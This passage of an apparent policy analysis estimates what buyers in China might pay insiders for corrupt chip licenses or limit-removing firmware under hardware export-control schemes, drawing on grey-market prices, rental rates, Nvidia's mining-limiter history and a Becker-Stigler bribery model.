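| $4.85 | One-year contracts in China, April 2026 | $7 million | $425 million |
| $7.19 | Liquid Compute's US rate, late November 2026 | $11 million | $630 million |
| $9.50 | Nebius's price from October 2026 | $15 million | $830 million |
| $10.70 | Chinese purchase price over an assumed four years | $17 million | $940 million |
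| $12 | Top of SpaceX's reduced range | $19 million | $1.05 billion |

All of these rents are likely to change. During 2026 the rent for a B200, another Blackwell chip, rose 120 percent from its January level, and the rent for the older H200 rose 160 percent, according to research by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Then, late in the year, multiyear rents for some advanced chips reportedly fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks. The $630 million figure could easily double or halve within a year.

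### How extra supply would lower the premium

The $2.3–3.6 billion figure multiplies today's premium by 10,000, but supplying Chinese buyers with that many more working chips would almost certainly lower the price. The premium exists because buyers are competing for very few chips, and each added server would have to go to someone willing to pay less than the last buyer.

Earlier prices show how far the premium can fall when supply is better. Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China in July 2025, after more than $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reportedly entered the country in three months. They put the markup at 50 percent, which works out to a premium of less than $21,000 per chip. In 2024, some restricted chips cost less to use in China than in the United States.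 Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

At the prices Lee and Li quote, $1 billion would buy between 2,000 and 2,400 servers. The 1,250 servers in the example would be more than half that number, and they would arrive in a market where B300s are now much scarcer.

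Nobody has measured how much the price would fall. If it halved, from $3 million to $1.5 million a server, the premium over an American price of $550,000 a server would drop from $306,000 per chip to $119,000, or by 61 percent. The total for 10,000 chips would fall from $3.1 billion to $1.2 billion. With an American price of $1.2 million, the premium would drop by 83 percent and the total would be $375 million. The premium falls faster than the price because the lawful cost of the server stays the same.

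Freedom Bunker's larger estimate has the same weakness. It starts from a Goldman Sachs figure for the electricity that China-linked AI work uses in Southeast Asian data centers. Freedom Bunker estimates that whoever moved one in ten of the chips behind that work into China would make a gross profit of $6 billion to $11 billion. It assumes a gain of $225,000 to $280,000 per chip, which implies about 27,000 to 39,000 chips, or at least 3,300 servers. The first few hundred servers might sell for $3 million each, but the rest would have to sell for less.

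On 16 November BIS announced that it would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. According to Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, sellers then offered thousands of B300s outside China, many of them meant for data centers with Chinese customers, and rents outside China dipped. Inside China, prices stayed near their peak. A week before the announcement, the Chinese price had already reached $2.8 million, so the rule can't explain most of the autumn increase.

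Wu told The Washington Post that tighter limits would raise the price, but that past a certain point demand would fall very low, which would be bad for business. A trader with few servers to sell can ask $3 million for each, but selling 1,250 would require customers who have so far stayed away because of the price.

A fall in the market price would matter less to an AI company that kept all 10,000 chips for its own work. If the company had planned to buy 1,250 servers from traders, its orders would have pushed the price above $3 million, and the signatures would save it more than today's premium suggests. But if it would never have bought so many at that price, the signatures are worth whatever it can earn or achieve with the computing, and rent is a better guide to that value than the premium.

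### Paying for every renewal

Short licenses would divide the $630 million into small installments. If each license lasted 6.4 days, a chip would need about 57 a year, and 10,000 chips would need about 570,000. Each round of renewals would be worth $11 million to the buyer. A sensible buyer would not pay much more than that at once, because the insider might be moved to another job or arrested before the next round. To share in the full amount, an insider would have to keep signing all year.

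The arrangement might not last. If there is a 2 percent chance before each renewal that it ends, the buyer could expect about 34 of the 57 rounds on average, worth roughly $380 million instead of $630 million. If the chance is 5 percent, the average falls to 19 rounds and the value to $210 million. A cautious buyer would value the arrangement even lower, because a data center is expensive to build and the licenses it depends on could stop at any renewal.

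Repeated renewals could also strengthen the insider's position. Once the chips were working, the insider could ask for more money at each renewal, and the buyer would have to pay or leave them idle. A buyer who foresaw this would offer less at the start or insist on longer licenses. Short licenses therefore have a further benefit for a regulator, because they give the buyer and the insider less reason to trust each other.

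Automatic renewal would spare the buyer these problems. A single bribe that got the chips onto an approved list would be worth closer to the year's $630 million, or to the value of permanent permission if nobody ever checked the list.

### What lawful permission costs

The US government has put its own price on selling some AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that it would receive 25 percent of the revenue from approved sales of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. In January 2026 BIS began to review export license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, the lawyer Dilyn Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Loveless adds that the government collects its share through a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States for testing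 by an independent laboratory. Critics say the arrangement breaks a law against charging fees for export licenses, while supporters call it a lawful tariff.

The B300 does not qualify for these terms, but applying them to it shows how large the grey-market premium has become. The government's share, a quarter of the American server price, would be about $17,000 per chip if the server cost $550,000, or $37,500 if it cost $1.2 million. For 10,000 chips, the government would collect between $170 million and $375 million. If the server sells for $3 million in China, the premium is about eighteen times the government's share at the lower American price and six times at the higher one.

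If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted on these terms, an unauthorized license for an H200 would be worth little more than a quarter of the chip's price. Some buyers might pay extra to avoid the conditions, because the exporter must certify that the recipient has adequate security and checks its own customers. But export approval has not always led to shipments. Both governments had approved H200 exports by April, yet The Standard reported that none had shipped because the two sides disagreed about the terms of sale. Chinese customs later added to the shortage by freezing legally approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

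A change in American policy could also make an unauthorized B300 license worthless sooner. In November Trump suggested that Blackwell chips could go to China within two or three years, once newer generations were on the market. If buyers believed him, they would have less reason to pay for permanent permission. At the American rental rate, two to three years of use comes to $126,000–189,000 per chip, or about $1.3–1.9 billion for 10,000 chips.

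## What limit-removing firmware would be worth

Running 100,000 chips for a year on licenses that last 6.4 days would take about 5.7 million signatures. A single signature on limit-removing firmware could replace them all, since the firmware would run on every chip of the same model and need no renewal.

Limit-removing firmware might also work on more chips than smugglers could supply. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that a licensing mechanism might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise bar. For example, a government might let Chinese companies buy advanced chips on condition that firmware held them to a fifth of their full speed. Those companies could then buy the chips legally and in bulk, and anyone with limit-removing firmware could restore them to full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cautions that governments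 might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before relaxing export controls.

### Why the chipmaker could not easily recall it

Rollback protection blocks old firmware but not newer firmware that the chipmaker should never have signed. Petrie points out that a chip will run any signed release with a version number above its counter, so a single flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. He was writing about accidental flaws, but the same would be true of a release signed for a bribe.

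Suppose a chip's counter stands at version 7 and the corrupt release is version 9. Once the chipmaker found out, it could publish version 10, which would move the counter to 10 and block version 9 on any chip that installed it. Honest owners would install the update, but a buyer who had paid for version 9 would not, so the counter on that buyer's chips would never reach 10 and they could keep running version 9.

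Petrie would encourage owners to update by making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. A company that bought its chips lawfully and wants more might comply. An owner of smuggled chips would have less reason to, because it already does without Nvidia's service and has no approval to lose.

In 2021 Nvidia accidentally signed and released software that weakened a limit on one of its own products. That February it had begun selling a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limit that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A month later it released a driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, without the complete limiting code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia could not undo this because the driver had a genuine Nvidia signature, which the cards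 accepted, and no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but numerous copies were already online, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The damage was limited because some of the driver's other mining checks still worked and it ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that in May Nvidia began shipping cards that required a minimum driver version, which shut out older drivers without the limit. An AI chipmaker could do something similar by raising the counter at the factory, but neither measure affects hardware that customers already have.

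Early discovery would therefore matter mainly by limiting how many chips could use the firmware. At an assumed 10,000 new chips a month, a buyer would have 30,000 chips able to run the corrupt release if it were discovered after three months, and 120,000 if it were discovered after a year. Two hardware websites noticed Nvidia's mistake within about a week, but Nvidia had released that driver publicly. Firmware sent privately to one company could stay hidden for much longer.

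An owner who refused updates would miss later fixes, and new software might eventually stop working with the old firmware. For a chip with a useful life of about four years, these problems might not matter until near the end.

### The value of 100,000 chips at full speed

The value of the firmware to everyone who could use it is:

value = chips × share of full output regained × value of a chip-year × years of use

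The share regained is the part of the chip's output that the cap withholds. If firmware limits a chip to 20 percent of full output, removing the limit regains 80 percent. A chip-year is a year's use of one chip at full speed, worth about $63,000 at the American rental price. For an assumed 100,000 chips with an assumed cap of 20 percent, one year is worth:

100,000 × 0.8 × $63,000 × 1 ≈ $5.0 billion

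A fleet of this size is plausible for a leading AI developer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what such a developer uses to train a system. At the previous section's rents of $4.85 to $12 an hour, the year's value would be between $3.4 billion and $8.4 billion.

The next table keeps the rent at $7.19 an hour and varies the other numbers, which are all assumptions. A cap of zero means the chips cannot run at all without a license.

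| Chips | Cap, as a share of full output | One month of use | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | $42 million | $504 million | $2.0 billion |
| 100,000 | 80% | $105 million | $1.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 100,000 | 50% | $263 million | $3.2 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 100,000 | 20% | $420 million | $5.0 billion | $20 billion |
| 100,000 | 0% | $525 million | $6.3 billion | $25 billion |
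| 500,000 | 20% | $2.1 billion | $25 billion | $101 billion |

The one-month column applies only if, soon after discovery, the authorities can seize the chips or otherwise stop them from running. If they can't, the four-year column is closer, although it assumes rents stay the same. If rents fell by 30 percent a year, for example, four years of the main example would be worth $12.8 billion instead of $20 billion.

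The largest figures are the least reliable, because unlocking that many chips would lower prices. Removing the cap from 100,000 chips would add as much computing as 80,000 new chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers. That is eight times the 1,250 servers that would be enough to push prices down if they arrived in China. If rents halved as a result, the $5.0 billion would also halve, at least for an owner who rented the chips out.

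The formula also assumes that a chip running at a fifth of its speed is worth a fifth as much. It may be worth less than that for training a large AI model, because five slow chips need more electricity, space and networking than one fast chip. A cap on calculation speed might make little difference to work that depends mainly on how quickly the chip can reach its memory, so firmware that removed the cap would be worth less for that work than the formula suggests.

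### What miners paid for full speed

The mining limit allows a rough check on this assumption because buyers could choose between limited and unlimited versions of the same card. After limiting the RTX 3060, Nvidia put the limit on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labeled them "Lite Hash Rate," as it announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The two versions performed the same in games.

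TechSpot (2021) compared the eBay prices of limited and unlimited cards in August 2021. By then, outside developers had raised the limited cards from 50 to 70 percent of their full mining speed, so an unlimited card mined about 43 percent faster than a limited one. Most limited RTX 3060 Tis sold for around $850, and the unlimited version cost at least $1,250, or 47 percent more, which fits the formula well. The formula fits the RTX 3080 less well. Limited cards cost $1,400 to $1,500 and unlimited ones cost $1,800 or more, which is 20 to 29 percent more at $1,800.

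Gamers probably account for part of the shortfall. They lost nothing from the limit, so their demand held up the price of limited cards. Fewer AI chip buyers would be indifferent to a cap.

The extra $400 for an RTX 3060 Ti also suggests roughly how far ahead miners were looking. Smith had put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day in March. If an unlimited RTX 3060 Ti made the same in August, the 30 percent that the limit still withheld was worth $1.50 a day, and a miner would have needed about nine months to earn back the $400. Over nine months, the 100,000-chip example would be worth $3.8 billion. An AI company might plan further ahead than a miner, since cryptocurrency prices were volatile and Ethereum was due to stop using graphics cards.

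Partial workarounds made full speed less valuable. Under the original limit, an unlimited card mined twice as much as a limited one, but once limited cards reached 70 percent of full speed, it mined only 43 percent more. If engineers found a way to raise capped AI chips from 20 to 60 percent of full output, limit-removing firmware would regain 40 percent of full output instead of 80, and the $5.0 billion would fall to $2.5 billion.

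Some miners put up with the limit. One owned nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. An AI company could likewise accept the limit and use more chips, if they were cheap enough.

In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored almost all the limited cards to full speed. This should have removed any reason to pay more for an unlimited card, but little reason remained by then. TechSpot (2022) had reported in April that demand from miners had collapsed. An RTX 3080 Ti was earning less than $3 a day, so a miner who bought one at its official price would need over 400 days to recover the cost. Around this time legcramp, an anonymous user of the message board HardForum, saw a price difference of only $100 between limited and unlimited RTX 3060 Tis and none between RTX 3080s.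 The post is undated and weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fall in mining profits.

In *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Tom's Hardware expected NiceHash's software to have little effect on the market, since a card would still need nearly a year to pay for itself. Card prices kept dropping, and by the end of June they had fallen 57 percent on average since January, according to the site's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022).

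Ethereum stopped using graphics cards on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia removed its limit on mining speed in an ordinary driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar cryptocurrency and found that its speed rose from 75 to more than 103 million calculations a second, though mining lost money at either speed. Miners had paid an extra $400 a card for this performance 14 months before Nvidia gave it away.

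A buyer of AI firmware would face the same danger. The firmware might keep working for years, but a fall in rents could make it nearly worthless much sooner.

### Paid features and slower chips for China

Unlocking a feature can be cheap when the chip is useful without it. Intel sold two generations of its Xeon server processors with a program called On Demand, which let customers pay to activate features already built into the chip. These included circuits that sped up particular jobs, such as moving or encrypting data. Customers could pay a one-time fee or pay by use, according to TechRadar's *Intel officially launches its pay-as-you-go CPU platform*.

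Actual prices are hard to find. The retailer CDW lists an *Intel Virtual RAID on CPU Right-To-Use license (RTU) (electronic delivery)* for $154.99. The license is for one model of server and covers a function that manages groups of storage drives. Intel included the same function in its On Demand program, but CDW does not say whether its license was part of that program.

Intel had trouble selling these upgrades. ServeTheHome pointed out that Intel had not cut the price of processors with locked features, and TechRadar reported that cloud companies refused to pay again for something already in the chip. Intel archived the program's public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and its newer Xeon 6 processors do not offer On Demand.

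The $155 price is weak evidence of how much an AI company would pay to remove a severe cap. Intel's processors did their main job without the optional features, whereas a cap of 20 percent would withhold most of what an AI company wanted from the chip. The price was also a shop's asking price for a lawful upgrade, and customers might have paid far more. On Demand is better evidence that a weak limit creates little reason to bribe anyone.

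Chinese prices for Nvidia's H100 and H800 may not offer a closer comparison, because how much a customer lost by using the H800 depended on how many chips had to work together. Nvidia made the H800 for China after American rules barred the H100, and sold it there until the United States barred it too in October 2023. It did the calculations used in most AI work as fast as the H100, but its connections to other chips were slower.

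Even a reliable price gap between the H100 and the H800 would be hard to interpret. Chinese buyers could get H100s only on the grey market, so the price included smugglers' costs and profits as well as the value of faster connections. The gap would probably overstate what an H800 owner would pay to remove the chip's limit.

### Why a copied release loses its resale value

A company that paid for limit-removing firmware might hope to recover the money by selling copies. This would be harder than reselling smuggled chips, because customers could copy the firmware and sell it to others. A trader who sells a chip no longer has it, and a chip license is useless on any other chip.

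Suppose ten Chinese companies each own 10,000 chips with a cap of 20 percent. Limit-removing firmware would be worth about $504 million a year to each company and $5.0 billion a year to all ten combined. If the first company sold a copy to the second for $300 million, both could then offer it to the third. They could undercut each other, and each sale would add another competitor, so the price would soon approach the cost of copying a file. The first company could try to forbid resale, but it could hardly enforce that contract in court.

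Each sale would also increase the chance that the chipmaker heard about the firmware. Discovery would bring inspections and prevent the buyer from using the firmware on chips made later. So a company might prefer to keep it to itself, particularly if its rivals' chips stayed slow.

The first company's best offer would therefore be closer to $504 million for each year it expected to use the firmware, plus whatever it could earn from a few early sales. If it thought a rival might buy the firmware and let it leak, it might wait and offer nothing. A government that wanted all ten companies to have faster chips would benefit from every copy, so the $5.0 billion could be the right starting point for its offer.

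### How design could shrink the prize

A chipmaker could make copying useless by tying each firmware signature to a list of chip identity numbers. Intel did something like this with On Demand, which activated a feature on one particular processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*. The component that verifies the firmware at startup would have to check the chip's number against the list, because firmware written without the cap could also omit this check.

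If each signature covered a thousand chips, it would be worth about $50 million a year at a cap of 20 percent, and a buyer would need 100 signatures for the whole fleet. An insider could charge for each one, so the total bribe might be no smaller, but approving 100 unusual releases would be much riskier than approving one. The chipmaker would also have more work, because it now signs each release once for all its customers and would instead have to produce a separate signature for every group of chips whenever it fixed a fault.

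An expiry date would also limit the firmware's value, since a buyer would need another corrupt signature to keep the chips running at full speed. The chip would have to check the date outside the firmware too, using a clock or counter that its owner couldn't reset. A short expiry would make firmware something like a chip license, with the same burden of renewal.

In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker alone signs firmware. If the startup hardware also required the regulator's signature, limit-removing firmware would be just as valuable, but a bribed engineer at the chipmaker could not release it without help from the regulator or a mistake there. The regulator would need people who could examine the firmware and confirm that the signed file matched the version they examined. These checks could delay urgent security fixes for every lawful customer.

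Limits built into the circuits would do the most to reduce the value of a corrupt firmware signature, because no firmware could remove them. Petrie's later design puts the regulator's public key permanently into the circuits of the security blocks, partly to prevent deliberate changes. Corruptly signed firmware could not replace that key or stop the blocks from requiring licenses, so the buyer would have to obtain licenses for each chip instead.

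A public key fixed permanently in a chip's circuits cannot be replaced if the matching private key leaks, which is a serious disadvantage. Whoever held the leaked key could license those chips for the rest of their working lives. Under the firmware design, the chipmaker could at least send a new public key to owners willing to update. Permanent keys therefore make Petrie's proposal to use different keys for different batches more important. If 100,000 chips came from ten equal batches with separate keys, one leaked key would unlock 10,000 of them. Unlocking them would be worth $630 million a year if they could not otherwise run.

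Hardware limits also couldn't be added to chips already in use. A chipmaker that had relied on firmware to limit those chips would still have to protect its signing process for them, even if every new model had the limit built into its circuits.

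## Cheaper routes that cap what a buyer would pay

The cost of a buyer's best alternative sets a ceiling on the bribe. For someone who hasn't yet bought chips and wants permanent permission, the ceiling is roughly:

highest sensible payment = cost of the cheapest other route − lawful price of a locked chip

The other route also has to be large enough. A trader with three servers sets no ceiling for a buyer who needs 1,250.

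A buyer would also pay less for a corrupt license because a regulator that discovers it may be able to cut the chip off, while an unlocked chip keeps working even after the authorities learn who has it. At December's price of $375,000 for a smuggled B300 and $69,000 for a lawful one, a buyer would pay at most $306,000 per chip for a license. Assuming a one-in-four chance of losing the chip soon after purchase, that maximum falls by $94,000 to $212,000.

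### Smuggled chips without locks

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had moved the computing power of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That figure is the median, and the 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their speed at 8-bit calculations.

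Epoch reached the figure in two ways:

- **Chips leaving lawful channels.** Epoch listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and raised it for cases nobody noticed. Its median assumption was that a quarter of all diversion comes to light, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. The result was about 530,000.
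- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass these dealers, it arrived at about 700,000.

Epoch combined the two by averaging simulated results, which it acknowledges raised the median and narrowed the range, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than published. Two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and press reports about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of the first list. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

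CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's estimate of 169,000. That agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch used CNAS's method of counting sellers. Customs records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

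Even the low estimate is large compared with the purchases considered so far. Epoch's totals imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. If a B300 counts the same, 10,000 of them would equal about 25,000 H100s, which is less than three weeks of the flow Epoch estimates for 2025.

Smugglers' margins were also modest then. Epoch lists one dealer who bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and resold them for $103 million, a margin of about $26,500 per chip. Another bought 4,800 for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, or about $10,400 per chip. While buyers could get unlocked chips at those margins, nobody would have paid much more than the same margin for a signature on a comparable locked chip.

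A signature might be worth nothing to a buyer. If locked and unlocked chips are equally hard to smuggle, the buyer will smuggle unlocked ones. A signature saves the buyer the smuggler's margin only if locked chips are easier to move, for example because governments allow their sale in places where unlocked chips remain barred.

Supply has tightened since the period Epoch's estimate covers. Two resellers said that deliveries of B300 servers now take several weeks or longer, according to Freedom Bunker. A trader told the New York Post that supplies in China could run out within two or three months, according to Hindustan Times, but he sells the chips and gains if buyers expect a shortage.

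### Rented chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent restricted chips in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity to a customer was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, described the cloud as the easiest route for companies that could not import the chips.

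At today's prices, the option to rent caps what a buyer would pay for a corrupt signature at a lower amount than smuggling does. Renting a B300 for four years at $7.19 an hour costs $252,000. A buyer with a corruptly licensed chip would avoid that rent but pay about $69,000 for the chip and $7,000 for electricity, so the signature would be worth at most $176,000 per chip. If rents fell 30 percent a year, that cap would be $84,000. The cost of a building and staff would lower both caps.

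The new rule closes much of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with headquarters in China or another listed country. The rule also covers data centers that start doing so later. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. The bureau will consider license applications case by case.

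A second part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if they meet reporting requirements. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers already serving Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

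National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing speed in American export rules, or roughly the capacity of 750 H100s. A small company can therefore still rent what it needs and would have little reason to pay a signer. A company that wants 10,000 B300s is far over the limit. It might split its work among many smaller rentals, although the rule adds together data centers that share work. Tang and Tran had pointed out this weakness in usage thresholds generally.

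Owning the data center would not remove a Chinese company's need for a license. BIS guidance of 31 May had already confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses for these chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Nvidia appears to have gone further than the rule requires. Three unnamed sources told the Financial Times that it had instructed manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia declined to comment. One of the sources called the halt a stopgap until the government explains how to apply for licenses, and said American-owned operators seemed to be exempt, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses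 Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

Before anyone knew how long the halt would last, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. If a court agreed, large Chinese companies could go back to renting and would offer signers less. Meanwhile, the rule may increase smuggling, since Tang and Tran expected tighter cloud access to push some companies toward buying hardware.

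### Older American chips and Chinese ones

An H200 is slower than a B300, but a company that could lawfully buy enough H200s would have little need to bribe someone for a B300 license. The Bureau of Industry and Security has considered H200 exports to China case by case since January, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), but total H200 shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

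If an H200 sells for $32,000, the US government's 25 percent charge brings it to $40,000. By Epoch's measure, 2.5 H200s match one B300, so matching a B300 would cost $100,000. That is only $31,000 more than a lawful B300, although the buyer would also need more electricity, space and networking.

The Chinese customs freeze has kept the licenses from producing normal trade. Months after the policy changed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to a Chinese company, Tom's Hardware reported. A Shenzhen reseller offers H200s, but smugglers could have brought them in.

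The obstacle is therefore largely in Beijing. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese officials approved some imports on condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips. If Beijing let the H200s in, Chinese companies would pay a corrupt American signer less, even if Washington changed nothing.

Chinese chips do less to limit what a buyer would pay, because there are too few of them and they are harder to use. Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR in March, but output is limited and Huawei's software trails CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

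This could change, since Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese technology companies are shifting more of their 2027 budgets to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Moving to another chip means rewriting and testing software, which is expensive the first time. A company that has already done it would pay less for permission to use Nvidia's chips.

### Breaking the lock

A buyer could also pay engineers to defeat the license check. The price is unknown, but the buyer would probably pay a large fixed cost to find a method and a smaller cost to apply it to each chip.

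If finding a way to bypass the license requirement cost $50 million and applying it cost $2,000 a chip, 10,000 chips would cost $70 million, or $7,000 each. No buyer would pay an insider more than that for the same result. For 100 chips, the cost would be more than $500,000 each, so the buyer would look for another route. If someone then published the method, as NiceHash did for Nvidia's mining limit, everyone else would avoid the $50 million fixed cost.

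### How the ceiling would rise

The table gives the ceiling under each route, assuming the route can supply 10,000 chips and the buyer can obtain locked B300s at the lawful price.

| Cheapest other route | Ceiling per chip | Ceiling for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating the lock (assumed costs) | $7,000 | $70 million |
| Unlocked B300s at late-2025 prices | $11,000 | $110 million |
| Lawful H200s (assumed price) | $31,000 | $310 million |
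| B300s rented abroad | $84,000–176,000 | $0.8–1.8 billion |
| Unlocked B300s at December 2026 prices | $306,000 | $3.1 billion |

The cheapest available route sets the cap on what a buyer would pay. During 2025 a buyer could rent chips abroad or buy them from smugglers at a small markup, so the cap was near the top of the table. In December 2026 the cap for a buyer of thousands of chips would be close to the bottom row, if traders could deliver that many.

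A licensing rule would only gradually raise the most a buyer would pay for a signature, because chips already sold would have no lock. If, for example, the rule covered every chip made from January 2028 and chips lasted four years, the last unlocked chips would run until the end of 2031, and buyers who saw the rule coming would stockpile them. Signatures for the newest chip models would gain value first, since those models would have no unlocked version. Once the old chips wore out and the other routes closed, the only limit on what a buyer would pay would be what they could earn or achieve with the computing.

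### Companies and governments as buyers

A buyer that can rent computing has no reason to pay a bribe larger than the rent, however much it values the computing. A company compares the cost of computing with the money it expects to make from it, while a government may want it for weapons or intelligence work that has no market price, a use BIS gives as a reason for its rule. If a government valued a year's use of 10,000 B300s at an assumed $3 billion but could rent them for $630 million, it would still pay a signer no more than $630 million. Its higher valuation would matter only if it couldn't get the computing any other way.

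A military agency might reach that point sooner than a company, because it would hesitate to run secret work in a foreign data center. But unlike a company, it could order domestic chipmakers to serve it first or take over chips that Chinese companies already own. Computing equal to 10,000 B300s is less than 4 percent of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips alone. Taking chips from companies would not increase China's total, so a government that wanted to raise that total would have a stronger reason to pay for signatures.

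Beijing's recent conduct suggests that it does not want American chips, whatever their price. It has blocked the H200. It also told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips, and those less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign ones, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Some public bodies have not followed that preference. The Washington Post found purchase orders for restricted Nvidia hardware in the records of Chinese public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware, and B300s turned up in a data center used by the state-owned China Telecom.

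## What a signing insider stands to lose

At December's prices, a buyer with no cheaper option might pay up to $3.1 billion for permanent use of 10,000 chips. The person able to grant that use might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Whether that person would sell depends on their reservation bribe, the smallest payment that would make up for the risks.

### The smallest bribe worth taking

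This reasoning comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), who considered in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* how a government should pay enforcers so that they don't take bribes from the people they police. If the job is worth much more than the enforcer's next best option, dismissal is a serious loss and a small bribe isn't worth the risk. A set of study notes, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), presents this as a two-period game in which the government sets each period's wage high enough to outweigh what an enforcer would gain from a bribe.

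Becker and Stigler wanted to find the right wage for a given bribe. The same comparison gives the smallest bribe for a given wage. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch the insider, *L* the insider's loss if they do, and *B* the bribe. An insider who refuses gains and loses nothing. An insider who accepts has a chance of 1 − *p* of keeping both the bribe and the job. Otherwise the authorities confiscate the bribe and the insider loses *L*. Accepting is worthwhile on average only if:

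(1 − *p*) × *B* ≥ *p* × *L*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives the reservation bribe:

*B* ≥ *pL* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The insider keeps the bribe only if undetected, so the smallest acceptable bribe rises steeply with the chance of detection. At a 20 percent chance, it is a quarter of what the insider would lose if caught. At 50 percent it equals that loss, and at 90 percent it is nine times the loss.

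### Pay and unvested stock

Nvidia's May 2026 proxy statement listed an ordinary employee's yearly pay as $282,050, according to Analytics Insight's *NVIDIA CEO Pay Package Drops 27%*. The article calls this an average, but American companies must disclose the median, so half of Nvidia's employees probably earn more. A security engineer trusted with firmware signing is likely to be among them, and $400,000 a year seems a reasonable assumption.

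The loss is less than the whole salary, since someone who leaves Nvidia in disgrace can still work. Assuming the engineer could earn $150,000 a year elsewhere after a conviction, the loss would be $250,000 a year, or $4 million over 16 years. An employee on the median salary would take about 30 years to lose as much.

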